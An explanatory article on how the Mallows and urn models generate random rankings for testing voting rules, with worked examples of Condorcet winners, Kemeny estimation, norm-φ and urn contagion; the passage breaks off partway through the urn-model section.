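# The Mallows and urn models as synthetic benchmarks for voting rules

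## Why voting rules are tested on random rankings

The Mallows model and the Pólya-Eggenberger urn model generate random rankings. Researchers in voting theory use them to produce many artificial elections on which to test voting rules. The Mallows model scatters votes around one central ranking. In the urn model, a ranking becomes more likely to appear again once a voter has cast it. Researchers have also examined whether these artificial elections resemble real ones, using data such as rankings built from the film ratings that Netflix released for a prize competition.

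### A nine-voter election

A voting rule works on a profile (or election), which is a set of candidates together with one ranking of them per voter. The candidates need not be people: Zwicker (2016), in *Introduction to the Theory of Voting*, mentions the different sums a town might spend on a new firehouse. With m candidates there are m! possible rankings without ties, so three candidates allow six. Suppose nine voters use three of the six:

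| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 3 | C > B > A |
| 2 | B > C > A |

Three voting rules each elect a different candidate from the same nine ballots. Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places, which is A with four. The Borda rule gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them on each ballot and elects the candidate with the most points. B wins with 11, while A and C get 8 each. Instant-runoff voting, which is the single transferable vote (STV) with one seat, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choice, repeating until someone has a majority. Here B is eliminated first, both of B's ballots go to C, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

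Other rules compare the candidates two at a time. Five of the nine voters prefer B to A, six prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others. The Copeland rule elects the candidate who wins the most pairwise comparisons. Maximin looks at the fewest supporters each candidate has in any comparison and elects the candidate for whom that number is highest. The number is five for B, four for A and three for C.

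The Kemeny rule uses a measure of how far apart two rankings are, usually swap distance, which is the number of candidate pairs that the two rankings order differently. *Map of Elections* (2024), a doctoral thesis by Stanisław Szufa, defines it equivalently as the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates that turns one ranking into the other. The distance between A > B > C and B > C > A is two. The distance between A > B > C and C > B > A is three, the largest possible with three candidates. Kemeny picks the ranking with the smallest total swap distance to all the ballots and elects the candidate at its top. In the example, that ranking is B > C > A, with a total of 11 (two from each of four voters, one from each of three, and zero from the other two).

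Copeland, maximin and Kemeny all elect B because they always elect the Condorcet winner when one exists. Lecture slides by Shah and Micha list Copeland and Kemeny among the rules with this property. Maximin has it too, because a Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in its worst pairwise contest, while every other candidate gets less than half in theirs. Plurality, Borda and instant-runoff do not always elect the Condorcet winner. Borda elects B here, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a profile of 21 voters in which the Condorcet winner finishes second under Borda, with 38 points to the winner's 44.

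Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If one of the three C > B > A voters swaps the bottom two candidates and votes C > A > B, then A beats B by 5 to 4, while B still beats C by 6 to 3 and C still beats A by 5 to 4. This majority cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox.

A rule's Condorcet efficiency is how often it elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. If 900 out of 1,000 profiles had a Condorcet winner and plurality elected that candidate in 720 of those 900, its Condorcet efficiency would be 80%. The original profile would count in favour of Borda and against plurality and instant-runoff, while the altered one would not count because it has no Condorcet winner.

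### What a test measures

The nine ballots prove that plurality can elect a candidate who loses to every rival head-to-head, as A does, but they don't show how often that happens. A defect that occurs in one election in ten may be a reason to drop a rule, while one that occurs in one in a million probably is not. Most tests of voting rules therefore count how often a given paradox occurs, or how often two rules elect the same candidate.

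They also count how often a voter or group can manipulate a rule by misreporting their rankings to get a result they prefer. In the example, the three C > B > A voters can manipulate plurality by putting B first. B then wins with five votes, and they prefer B to A.

Other tests measure how long a voting rule takes to compute. The obvious way to find a Kemeny ranking is to compare all m! possible rankings of m candidates, which is six rankings for three candidates and 3,628,800 for ten. Theorists can say how the work grows in the worst case, but someone who wants to use such a rule needs to know how long a good program takes on ordinary profiles. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) lists running times and the quality of approximate solutions as common subjects of experiments, along with the frequency of manipulation.

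### Why the ballots are artificial

All of these counts need profiles, preferably thousands of them, but complete rankings from real people are hard to get. Mattei and Walsh introduced PrefLib, a public library of real preference data, in *PREFLIB* (2013) and described the obstacles to collecting and sharing such data. People answer only a limited number of questions about their preferences and often have trouble putting them into words. Privacy rules out sharing some data, and some researchers prefer not to share theirs.

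At its launch, PrefLib had over 2,000 datasets, but only 220 consisted of complete rankings without ties. Another 118 consisted of incomplete rankings, including many of the actual elections, from Dublin, Glasgow and European trade unions. Many of those voters had ranked only their top choice. Dropping such ballots, or completing them at random, adds assumptions that the voters did not supply. PrefLib has grown considerably since, but the number of candidates is still a limit. Szufa and colleagues note that many real sources cover just three or four candidates, though elections with 15 or more are not uncommon.

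A statistical culture, a probability model that generates random profiles, avoids these problems. The experiments in *Query-Based Committee Selection* (2026) used 5,000 generated elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters each. Nobody could collect that much data from real voters, because each would have to rank 100 candidates. The generated rankings are complete, and anyone can repeat the experiment with fresh draws. If the culture has a parameter, researchers can also move the electorate step by step from near-unanimity to disorder and see when a rule starts to fail, which they can't do with a fixed dataset.

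A result from randomly generated elections may reflect the model that generated them rather than the voting rule being tested. If plurality misses the Condorcet winner in a fifth of generated elections, the cause may be plurality itself or the way the model distributes votes, and the count alone doesn't show which.

### Impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture

Impartial culture (IC) draws each voter's ranking independently and uniformly from all m! rankings of m candidates. Under impartial anonymous culture (IAC), only the number of voters who cast each ranking matters, and every possible set of these totals is equally likely.

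IAC produces lopsided electorates far more often than IC, though their definitions sound alike. For three candidates and nine voters, IC has 6⁹ equally likely lists of ballots, about ten million. Six of these are unanimous, so all nine voters agree about once in 1.7 million elections. Under IAC, an election is a collection of votes in no particular order, and all such collections are equally likely. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) gives their number, for m candidates and n voters, as the binomial coefficient "m! + n − 1 choose n". Here that is "14 choose 9", or 2,002. Six of these are unanimous, so all nine voters agree about once in 334 elections.

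The contrast between IC and IAC is sharper in large electorates. Under IC with three candidates, each of the six rankings gets close to a sixth of the vote and each candidate gets close to a third of the first places, so the probability that any candidate has a majority of first places goes to zero. Under IAC, the shares stay random however many people vote. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) gives 7/16 as the limiting probability that no candidate has such a majority, so some candidate has one in more than half of large elections.

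This affects results about voting rules. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024) concerns elections in which a losing candidate would have won if extra voters who rank that candidate last had turned up. When every voter ranks all three candidates, the limiting probability of this under instant-runoff is about 15.77% under IC and 7.29% under IAC. The paradox cannot arise when a candidate has a majority of first places, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. Among the IAC elections without a majority candidate, the rate is about 16.7%. Neither figure can be taken as the failure rate of instant-runoff voting, because both mostly reflect an assumption about how often elections are close.

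Few people defend either culture as a description of voters. Under IC, no candidate is better liked than another and no two voters have anything in common. Under IAC, a ranking such as A > B > C can become popular by chance, but this brings no extra support for similar rankings such as A > C > B. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) calls IC "highly unrealistic". Mattei and Walsh compared IC with the PrefLib rankings and found the real distributions further from IC than a deliberately bad stand-in in which half of all possible rankings never occur. They warn that their samples were too small for firm conclusions. A few dozen ballots spread over thousands of possible rankings will look uneven whatever process produced them.

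Both cultures are still used as baselines, partly because neither has a parameter to set and both allow exact calculation. For a large electorate under IAC, the probability of an event is the fraction of a geometric solid's volume that satisfies a list of inequalities, which software can compute. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) uses this method to show that, with three candidates, Condorcet's paradox has a probability of 1/16, and plurality has a probability of 1/36 of electing a candidate who loses to both rivals, as it did with the nine voters above. It also quotes an estimate by the voting theorists Gehrlein and Lepelley that probably more than half of all probability studies in the field have calculated the frequency of Condorcet's paradox, or the Condorcet efficiency of rules, under IC and IAC. New work still uses both cultures, if only to allow comparison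 with earlier results. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025), which trains and tests machine-learned rules for electing committees, includes both among its eight families of distributions.

Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) give a better argument for IC in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*. With three candidates, the probability of a cycle under IC approaches 0.088 as the electorate grows without limit. They proved that no other culture gives a higher probability, leaving aside those with a cycle already built into the underlying population. If the population leans even slightly towards one candidate in any pair, a large enough sample will reproduce that lean, and the probability of a cycle falls to zero. Cycles therefore persist only where every pair is exactly tied, and among the cultures that meet this condition, IC has the highest probability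 of a cycle.

So IC gives an upper bound on the probability of cycles, which is useful even if nobody thinks the model is realistic. But Tsetlin and colleagues only conjecture the result for more than three candidates, and they show that for any fixed number of voters, some culture produces cycles almost half the time. The theorem also does not cover other paradoxes.

### Proof, simulation, real data and surveys

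Researchers have studied the frequency of Condorcet winners in many ways, which makes it useful for comparing what different kinds of evidence can establish. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases too large to simulate. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number* (2022) shows that under IC, with 2k − 1 voters and a growing number of candidates m, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks in proportion to m raised to the power −(k − 1)/k. For three voters, k is 2, so the probability is proportional to 1/√m, and quadrupling the number of candidates halves it. The theorem applies only to IC, so results for other cultures require separate proofs.

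Often there is no known way to calculate a voting rule's behaviour exactly. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* computes exact probabilities under IAC but has to estimate them for neighbouring distributions, for which its authors know of no analytical technique. Simulation can be used with any distribution for which someone can write a generator. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports simulations by Brandt and Seedig, who used 15 voters under a spatial model and found a Condorcet winner in 98% of elections with three candidates and 59% of those with 50. Such figures hold for the settings tested, and interpolating or extrapolating from them is guesswork. A tutorial by Szufa, Faliszewski and colleagues, *Experiments in Computational Social Choice (Using Maps of Elections)*, lists "you never really know" among the problems with experiments.

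Real ballots show what happened in the elections that produced them. Gehrlein and Lepelley reviewed 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009 and concluded that Condorcet's paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon" (quoted in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*). This is consistent with the view that IC overstates how often cycles occur, but the studies cover only elections that left usable records, which are not a random sample of all elections.

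Boehmer and colleagues surveyed voting experiments published up to 2023 in three artificial-intelligence conference series, where much computational work on voting appears. They recorded the data, parameters and election sizes used in each of 163 papers. Their survey shows what researchers usually do and where the literature relies on one generator. It cannot show that a popular generator is a good one, since many authors may have copied their settings from earlier papers.

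## How the Mallows model works and what has been proved about it

The Mallows model makes a ranking less likely the more it differs from a central ranking. Colin Mallows proposed it in *Biometrika* in 1957, and some authors now call it the normal distribution of rankings.

### The formula

The model needs a central ranking and a dispersion parameter φ between 0 and 1. The probability of a ranking v is

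P(v) = φ^d / Z,

where d is the swap distance between v and the central ranking. Each further pair on which v departs from the central ranking multiplies its probability by φ. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all m! rankings add up to 1:

Z = (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

Suppose the central ranking is A > B > C and φ is 0.5. Then Z is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, and the six rankings have these probabilities:

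| Ranking | Swap distance from A > B > C | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 0 | 0.381 |
| B > A > C | 1 | 0.190 |
| A > C > B | 1 | 0.190 |
| B > C > A | 2 | 0.095 |
| C > A > B | 2 | 0.095 |
| C > B > A | 3 | 0.048 |

A comes first in 57% of votes, B in 29% and C in 14%. Each share is half the one before it because φ is 0.5. With any number of candidates, each candidate's expected first-place share is φ times that of the candidate just above it in the central ranking.

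At φ = 0 every vote equals the central ranking, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely, which is the impartial culture (IC) model. *Map of Elections* describes the elections in between as a path from perfect agreement to chaos. Elections with the same φ closely resemble each other, so researchers who want variety have to vary φ.

The formula counts every disagreement equally, so a voter is as likely to swap the top two candidates as the bottom two, even though only the first swap can change the outcome of a plurality election.

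### A judge who compares pairs

Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, traces the formula to a model attributed to Babington Smith (1950), in which a judge compares objects two at a time. The judge reports the ranking if the answers form one, but if they contain a cycle, discards them all and starts again. The general model has a separate probability for every pair, so ten objects need 45. Mallows cut these to two parameters. One lets the judge be more reliable about objects that are far apart in the true order, and the other sets a basic reliability for all pairs. Keeping only the basic reliability gives the model that voting researchers use, which Marden calls "perhaps the most famous of all".

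Suppose the judge gets each comparison wrong with probability p. To report a ranking at swap distance d from the true one, the judge must make exactly d errors, so the probability of that ranking is proportional to (p/(1 − p))^d. *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data* (Lu and Boutilier, 2014) derives the Mallows formula this way, with φ = p/(1 − p). A φ of 0.5 corresponds to an error rate of one in three.

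Marden warns that the probability of getting a comparison right differs from the probability that the finished ranking has that pair in the right order. With three candidates and φ = 0.5, the judge gets each comparison right with probability 0.667, but the finished ranking puts A above C with probability 0.762. The probabilities differ because the judge starts again whenever the answers form a cycle, which removes more wrong answers about A and C than right ones. The answers form a cycle with probability 4/9 when the judge wrongly puts C over A, but only 1/9 when the judge rightly puts A over C.

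For neighbours in the central ranking, the two probabilities coincide at 1/(1 + φ). *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025), which tests algorithms on Mallows profiles, gives this as the probability that a voter orders any given pair correctly. In finished rankings that holds only for neighbours. Kahng, Lee and colleagues, in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, prove the general formula. If one candidate is first in the central ranking and another is k-th, a vote has them in the right order with probability

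k/(1 − φ^k) − (k − 1)/(1 − φ^(k−1)).

At φ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.667 for k = 2, 0.762 for k = 3 and 0.992 for k = 10. The same formula applies to any two candidates that far apart in the central ranking, whatever their positions.

So one number determines how often voters misorder both close and distant pairs. This was a problem for Kahng and colleagues when they modelled the errors of a program that predicts people's preferences between food charities and gets about 90% of comparisons right. Setting 1/(1 + φ) to 0.9 would have made mistakes between charities 30 places apart almost impossible. To make such mistakes more likely, they assumed that the 90% applied to charities some distance apart and calculated φ from that.

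### Building a vote by repeated insertion

The judge's method generates votes slowly, because most attempts end in a cycle once there are more than a few candidates. With three candidates and φ = 0.5, the judge has to start again after two attempts in nine. With ten candidates and the same φ, only about one in 280,000 attempts produces a ranking.

Repeated insertion never has to start again. Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter (2004), in *The Repeated Insertion Model for Rankings*, gave the method its name while studying approval voting, and they showed that the Mallows model is a special case of it. The procedure takes the candidates in the order of the central ranking and inserts them one at a time into a growing list. The i-th candidate goes into position j of the list with probability

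φ^(i−j) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(i−1)).

The most likely position is the bottom of the list, where the candidate belongs, and each step up multiplies the probability by φ.

Take the central ranking A > B > C > D with φ = 0.5. One run might go as follows:

1. A starts the list.
2. B goes below A with probability 0.667 and above A with probability 0.333. In this run B goes above, giving B > A.
3. C goes third, second or first with probabilities 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. C goes third, giving B > A > C.
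4. D goes fourth, third, second or first with probabilities 0.533, 0.267, 0.133 and 0.067. D goes second, giving B > D > A > C.

The probability of this run is 0.333 × 0.571 × 0.133, or about 0.025. The vote differs from the central ranking on three pairs (B over A, D over A and D over C), so the Mallows formula gives the same probability, 0.5³ / (1.5 × 1.75 × 1.875).

The two probabilities always match, because inserting a candidate above k others creates exactly k disagreements with the central ranking, and later insertions cannot undo them. The powers of φ therefore multiply to φ^d, and the denominators multiply to Z.

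Insertion also shows that candidates at the bottom of the central ranking do not affect the order of those above them. If we generate votes over ten candidates and then delete the one ranked last in the central ranking, the resulting votes follow a nine-candidate Mallows model with the same φ.

### Votes as noisy reports of a true order

The judge in this story tries to find a correct order and sometimes fails. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet similarly assumed that policies have a true order from most to least beneficial, and that each voter judges each pair correctly with a probability above one half. The task is then to find the ranking most likely to be the true one given the votes, which statisticians call the maximum-likelihood estimate.

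For Mallows votes, the maximum likelihood estimate of the central ranking is Kemeny's ranking. The voters are independent, so the probability of a profile is the product of the probabilities of its votes. For n voters this is φ^D / Z^n, where D is the total swap distance from the central ranking to all the votes, and Z is the same for every central ranking. Since φ is less than 1, the probability is highest when D is smallest, and Kemeny's ranking is the one that minimizes D.

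In the nine-voter election from the previous section, Kemeny's ranking was B > C > A, with a total distance of 11. The other five rankings have totals of 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16. At φ = 0.5, the nine ballots are twice as probable under a central ranking of B > C > A as under the runner-up, B > A > C, and 32 times as probable as under the worst, A > C > B. At φ = 0.9, the first ratio falls to 1.11. The estimate is B > C > A for every φ strictly between 0 and 1, but the evidence for it weakens as φ increases.

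According to Lu and Boutilier, Condorcet proved this for three candidates, and the economist Peyton Young extended it to any number. John Kemeny had reached the same rule in 1959 by showing that it was the only method to satisfy a set of axioms. Lu and Boutilier then connected these results to the Mallows model.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of φ can also be found from the profile. It is the value at which the expected swap distance of a vote from the centre equals the average distance observed. In the nine-voter election, the average distance from Kemeny's ranking is 11/9, or 1.22, which gives an estimate of about 0.74. With so few votes, this is probably too low, because the centre was chosen to be as close as possible to those same votes.

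The argument for Kemeny's rule depends on the noise having the Mallows form. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) illustrates this with generated elections of 100 voters and 100 candidates, where each voter ranks ten candidates. Half of the experiment uses Mallows votes with φ = 0.4. The other half uses the Plackett-Luce model, which gives each candidate a strength and builds each vote from the top down, with stronger candidates more likely to be placed next. The maximum-likelihood method for each model tended to come closest to the true ranking when the votes came from that model. A test of accuracy on Mallows votes therefore favours Kemeny's rule.

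A true order may not exist. It is reasonable to assume one when judges estimate which of several cities is largest, but much less so when voters have opposed interests. Lu and Boutilier mostly treat differences between rankings as real differences in taste, and on that view Kemeny's ranking only estimates the centre of opinion. Kahng and colleagues note earlier research which found that the Mallows model may describe people's errors poorly even where there is a correct order.

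### Why voting rules agree in large Mallows electorates

With ten candidates, φ = 0.8 and a central ranking that starts A, B, C, a voter puts A above B with probability 1/1.8, or 55.6%. A majority does so in about 79% of elections with 51 voters and in more than 99.9% of elections with 1,001 voters. A beats C more often than it beats B, in about 91% of elections with 51 voters.

As the electorate grows, every pairwise majority comes to match the central ranking. Cycles disappear and A is the Condorcet winner, so Copeland, Kemeny and maximin all elect A. Kahng and colleagues list several rules that return the whole central ranking in this situation, including the pairwise-comparison rules Kemeny, Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze's method.

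Rules that can miss a Condorcet winner also elect A. Plurality does so because A has the largest expected share of first places. Under Borda, A has a higher expected score than B because A is more likely than B to beat each other candidate, and A also beats B head to head. The same reasoning applies to candidates further down the list.

Instant-runoff first eliminates the candidate at the bottom of the central ranking, who has the fewest expected first places. With that candidate deleted, the votes follow a nine-candidate Mallows model with the same φ, so the rule keeps eliminating candidates from the bottom up until only A is left.

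In a small electorate the rules can still differ, because some require more voters than others to elect A reliably. With φ = 0.8, A's expected share of first places is 22.4% and B's is 17.9%. With 51 voters, plurality puts A ahead of B in about 65% of elections, while a majority prefers A to B in 79%. With 1,001 voters, plurality puts A ahead in about 99%.

The number of voters needed also depends heavily on φ. At φ = 0.8, about 220 voters are enough for the majority to order two neighbouring candidates correctly 95% of the time, but at φ = 0.99 it takes more than 100,000.

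For any fixed φ strictly between 0 and 1, the Condorcet efficiency of all these rules approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, including rules that do badly under IC. This happens because the model has a single central ranking, and with enough voters every sensible rule elects the candidate at the top of it. If plurality and Kemeny elect the same candidate in 99% of simulated Mallows elections, that may therefore only show that the electorate was large or φ was low.

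### Mixtures of Mallows models

Real electorates often have more than one centre of opinion. A mixture of Mallows models allows for this by dividing voters into groups, each with its own central ranking, φ and share of the electorate. To generate a vote, the procedure picks a group with probability equal to its share, then draws a ranking from that group's model. Lu and Boutilier interpret the groups as types of voter, like a company's customer segments.

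A second group does not necessarily change who wins. Kahng and colleagues generate profiles from two groups with opposite central rankings and the same φ. When the shares are 70% and 30%, the larger group determines every pairwise majority, so a large electorate still reproduces that group's central ranking. The margins are smaller, however. At φ = 0.5, for example, A beats B with an expected 56.7% of the vote, down from 66.7% with one group. When the shares are equal, every pair is tied in expectation. Tsetlin and colleagues showed that, for three candidates, this is the condition under which cycles can persist however many people vote.

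A mixture of three Mallows models can have a majority cycle built in. For example, voters might be split equally among groups centred on A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, each with φ = 0.5. A voter ranks A above B with probability 0.667 in two of the groups and 0.238 in the third, so on average 52.4% of voters prefer A to B. By symmetry, the same share prefers B to C and C to A. A large electorate drawn from this mixture almost always has a majority cycle, which almost never happens with a single Mallows model.

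Mixtures can also make voting rules disagree where they would agree under a single model. Kahng and colleagues use a mixture to study voting rules applied to noisy predictions of people's rankings. In their setting, every voter has a true ranking, and the prediction is a Mallows vote centred on it. Suppose there are ten candidates, and 60% of voters rank X first and A second, while the other 40% rank A first and X last. All voters rank the remaining eight candidates in the same order. X is the Condorcet winner on the true rankings, because 60% of voters prefer X to every rival.

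When noise with φ = 0.5 is added, a third of the predicted votes in the larger group reverse X and A, because the two are neighbours in that group's ranking. Fewer than 1% reverse them in the smaller group, where they are at opposite ends. Overall, only about 40% of the predicted votes put X above A, and in a large electorate A becomes the Condorcet winner. Copeland, Kemeny and maximin switch from X to A, while Borda elects A with or without the noise.

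Kahng and colleagues proved that every rule that follows the pairwise majorities whenever they form a ranking can produce reversals like this one, even when the true margins are large. They also proved that Borda is very unlikely to reverse two candidates whose average Borda scores differ by a moderate amount, and that this risk shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They warn that the two theorems are not directly comparable, because a gap in Borda scores and a majority margin measure different things. Still, the example shows that Mallows noise does not favour Kemeny in every setting. Kemeny's advantage as an estimator requires all voters to share one central ranking.

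Mixtures are flexible, but someone has to choose the groups. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2020) note in *Learning Rich Rankings* that mixtures are often difficult to learn from data. Incomplete ballots make this harder. Lu and Boutilier proved that computing the likelihood of even a single Mallows model is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large class of difficult problems) when only a set of pairwise preferences is known for each voter. They developed an approximate sampling method and used it to fit mixtures to data with hundreds of candidates and thousands of voters.

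### What a fixed φ means as candidates are added

A φ of 0.5 describes a fairly divided electorate when there are three candidates and a nearly unanimous one when there are 100. *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2021) pointed out the problem with using the same φ for elections of different sizes and proposed a new parameter to correct it. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024), an extended version of a 2023 conference paper, then worked out the theory.

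The expected swap distance between a Mallows vote and the central ranking, for φ below 1, is

E = mφ/(1 − φ) − [φ/(1 − φ) + 2φ²/(1 − φ²) + … + mφ^m/(1 − φ^m)].

Under IC the expected distance is m(m − 1)/4, half the number of pairs of candidates. Normalised dispersion, or norm-φ, is the Mallows model's expected distance E divided by this number. It is 0 when all votes equal the central ranking and 1 under IC.

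For φ = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Candidates | Expected swap distance | Value under IC | norm-φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 7.27 | 22.5 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 97.3 | 2,475 | 0.04 |

Repeated insertion explains why the share of pairs in disagreement falls as candidates are added. A candidate joining a long list moves up past φ/(1 − φ) others on average, however many are already there. At φ = 0.5, each new candidate therefore adds about one disagreement, but the 100th candidate adds 99 new pairs. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy use the formula to prove that for any fixed φ below 1, norm-φ goes to zero as the number of candidates grows. So raising the number of candidates while holding φ constant also makes the voters agree more, which can distort experiments.

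### Converting norm-φ to φ

To use the normalised version, a researcher chooses norm-φ, converts it to the matching φ and generates votes in the usual way. No formula for the conversion is known, but Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy prove that the expected swap distance always rises with φ. Exactly one φ therefore matches each norm-φ, and a binary search will find it.

For ten candidates and a target norm-φ of 0.5, the search might begin at φ = 0.5, which gives a norm-φ of 0.32 and is too low. The midpoint between 0.5 and 1 is 0.75, which gives 0.63 and is too high. The next midpoint, 0.625, gives 0.46 and is too low. Each step halves the remaining interval, and the search converges to a φ of about 0.653.

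A norm-φ of 0.5 corresponds to φ = 0.504 with five candidates, 0.784 with 20, 0.899 with 50 and 0.946 with 100, according to Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues' conversion table. Their table divides by the number of all pairs, not half that number, so its values run from 0 to 0.5 and need doubling to give norm-φ. When there are many candidates, the gap between φ and 1 is roughly inversely proportional to their number, falling from 0.101 with 50 candidates to 0.054 with 100.

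### What each version keeps stable

Neither version keeps everything constant as candidates are added. The table compares a fixed φ of 0.5 with a fixed norm-φ of 0.5. "Top" and "bottom" mean the first and last candidates in the central ranking.

| Property of a vote | φ = 0.5, 10 candidates | φ = 0.5, 100 candidates | norm-φ = 0.5, 10 candidates | norm-φ = 0.5, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
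| Expected swap distance, as a share of its IC value | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average place of the top candidate | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 18 |
| Probability that the top candidate comes first | 50% | 50% | 35% | 5% |
| Probability of ordering two neighbours correctly | 67% | 67% | 60% | 51% |
| Probability that the top candidate is above the bottom one | 99% | almost 100% | 94% | 98% |

With a fixed φ, the top candidate's first-place share quickly approaches 1 − φ as candidates are added. The odds that a voter ranks one given candidate above another do not change, because new candidates join below both in the central ranking. In simulations, Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy also found that the top candidate's chances of winning under plurality, winning under Borda and being the Condorcet winner stay roughly constant.

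With a fixed norm-φ, three relative quantities level off as the number of candidates grows: the share of pairs in disagreement, the top candidate's average place as a fraction of the list, and the top candidate's odds of ranking above the bottom one. An average place of 2.7 out of ten and one of 18 out of 100 are both about a fifth of the way down.

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for a broad class of properties. If a property converges to different limits for different values of one parameter as the number of candidates grows, then it converges to the same limit for every value of the other parameter strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the top candidate's first-place share converges to a different limit for each fixed φ, but to zero for every fixed norm-φ above zero. No single parameter can preserve every property when the number of candidates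 changes, so researchers have to decide which ones should stay the same.

### Two pictures of adding a candidate

Considering where new candidates enter the central ranking makes it easier to decide whether to keep φ fixed. With a fixed φ, each new candidate joins at the bottom. A ten-candidate election is then a 100-candidate election restricted to the top ten candidates in the central ranking. This could suit a contest that starts with a few strong candidates and gradually attracts weaker ones.

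With a fixed norm-φ, a new candidate is more like one of random quality. Some new candidates rank near the top and compete with the leading candidate for first places, and the candidates as a whole become closer in quality. A ten-candidate election then resembles a 100-candidate election with 90 candidates removed at random. This seems closer to how sets of films or songs grow.

The fixed-φ picture follows exactly from repeated insertion. The fixed norm-φ picture has not been proved, so Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy tested it by experiment. They generated profiles of 100 votes over 200 candidates, deleted candidates at random until between 20 and 200 remained, and recorded the plurality winner's score. They then compared these scores with those from profiles generated directly at the smaller size. The two methods gave nearly identical results when norm-φ was fixed, but differed greatly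 when φ was fixed.

The authors recommend norm-φ in general, partly because the real rankings they examined behave more like it. *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (2025) tests rules for choosing a committee from candidates who arrive one at a time. It uses both versions and describes the normalised one as well suited to experiments with varying numbers of candidates.

Switching to norm-φ also changes how readily voting rules agree. With φ fixed, a given number of voters orders the top two candidates as reliably with 100 candidates as with ten. With norm-φ fixed at 0.5, the majority among 51 voters orders them correctly in about 94% of elections with ten candidates but only about 58% with 100. Raising the number of voters to 1,001 increases the 58% to only about 81%. The rules still agree once the electorate is large enough, but with many candidates it has to be much larger, which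 leaves more elections in which the rules can elect different candidates.

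## How the urn model works and what has been proved about it

In the urn model, each voter either ranks the candidates at random or copies an earlier voter's complete ballot. *Urn Models*, from the documentation of the Python vote-generation package prefsampling, traces the process to a 1923 article by Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya on the statistics of linked events. Berg's *Paradox of voting under an urn model* (1985) introduced it to voting theory to calculate how often Condorcet's paradox occurs. One parameter controls how alike the voters are, and certain values of it produce models that earlier researchers had studied separately.

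### Drawing votes from the urn

The urn starts with one ball for each of the *m*! rankings. For each voter, the procedure draws a ball at random, records its ranking as that voter's vote, and returns the ball together with *a* extra balls of the same ranking.

Before the i-th draw, the urn holds m! + (i − 1)a balls. If k earlier voters cast a certain ranking, 1 + ka of the balls carry it, so the next voter casts it with probability

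(1 + ka) / (m! + (i − 1)a).

With three candidates and a = 3, the urn starts with six balls, and the first vote is A > B > C with probability 1/6. If it is, the urn then holds nine balls, four of them marked A > B > C, so the second voter repeats that ranking with probability 4/9. If that also happens, the urn holds 12 balls, only one of which is marked C > B > A, so the third voter casts C > B > A with probability 1/12.

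The same three ballots could have come out in two other orders:

| Order of the votes | Probability |
|---|---|
| A > B > C, A > B > C, C > B > A | 1/6 × 4/9 × 1/12 = 1/162 |
| A > B > C, C > B > A, A > B > C | 1/6 × 1/9 × 4/12 = 1/162 |
| C > B > A, A > B > C, A > B > C | 1/6 × 1/9 × 4/12 = 1/162 |

All three orders have the same probability, and *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* explains why this always holds. The number of balls in the urn depends only on how many draws have taken place, so the denominators are the same in every order. Each numerator depends only on how often that ranking has already come up, so changing the order of the votes rearranges the numerators without changing their product.

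The probability of a whole profile, in which the rankings occur n₁, n₂, … times among n voters, is therefore the number of possible orders multiplied by the probability of any one of them:

n! / (n₁! n₂! …) × (product of the numerators) / [m! (m! + a) … (m! + (n − 1)a)].

A ranking that occurs n₁ times contributes the numerators 1, 1 + a, and so on up to 1 + (n₁ − 1)a.

Although the voters seem to act in sequence, their order doesn't matter. The last voter is as likely as the second to cast the same ballot as the first. Voting experiments normally start with one ball for each ranking, so each vote taken by itself is uniformly random and no candidate has an advantage before the first draw. *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2010) describes a more general urn that starts with unequal numbers of balls, so that some rankings are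 more popular from the outset.

### Copies and the contagion parameter

Some authors report the raw number of copies a, and others report the contagion parameter α = a/m!. The two can differ enormously. Brandt, Geist and Strobel, in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, added ten copies in elections with four candidates, which is an α of about 0.42. Ten copies would have a very different effect with other numbers of candidates:

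| Candidates | Possible rankings | α for ten copies | Probability that two voters cast the same ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1.67 | 69% |
| 4 | 24 | 0.42 | 32% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.083 | 8.5% |
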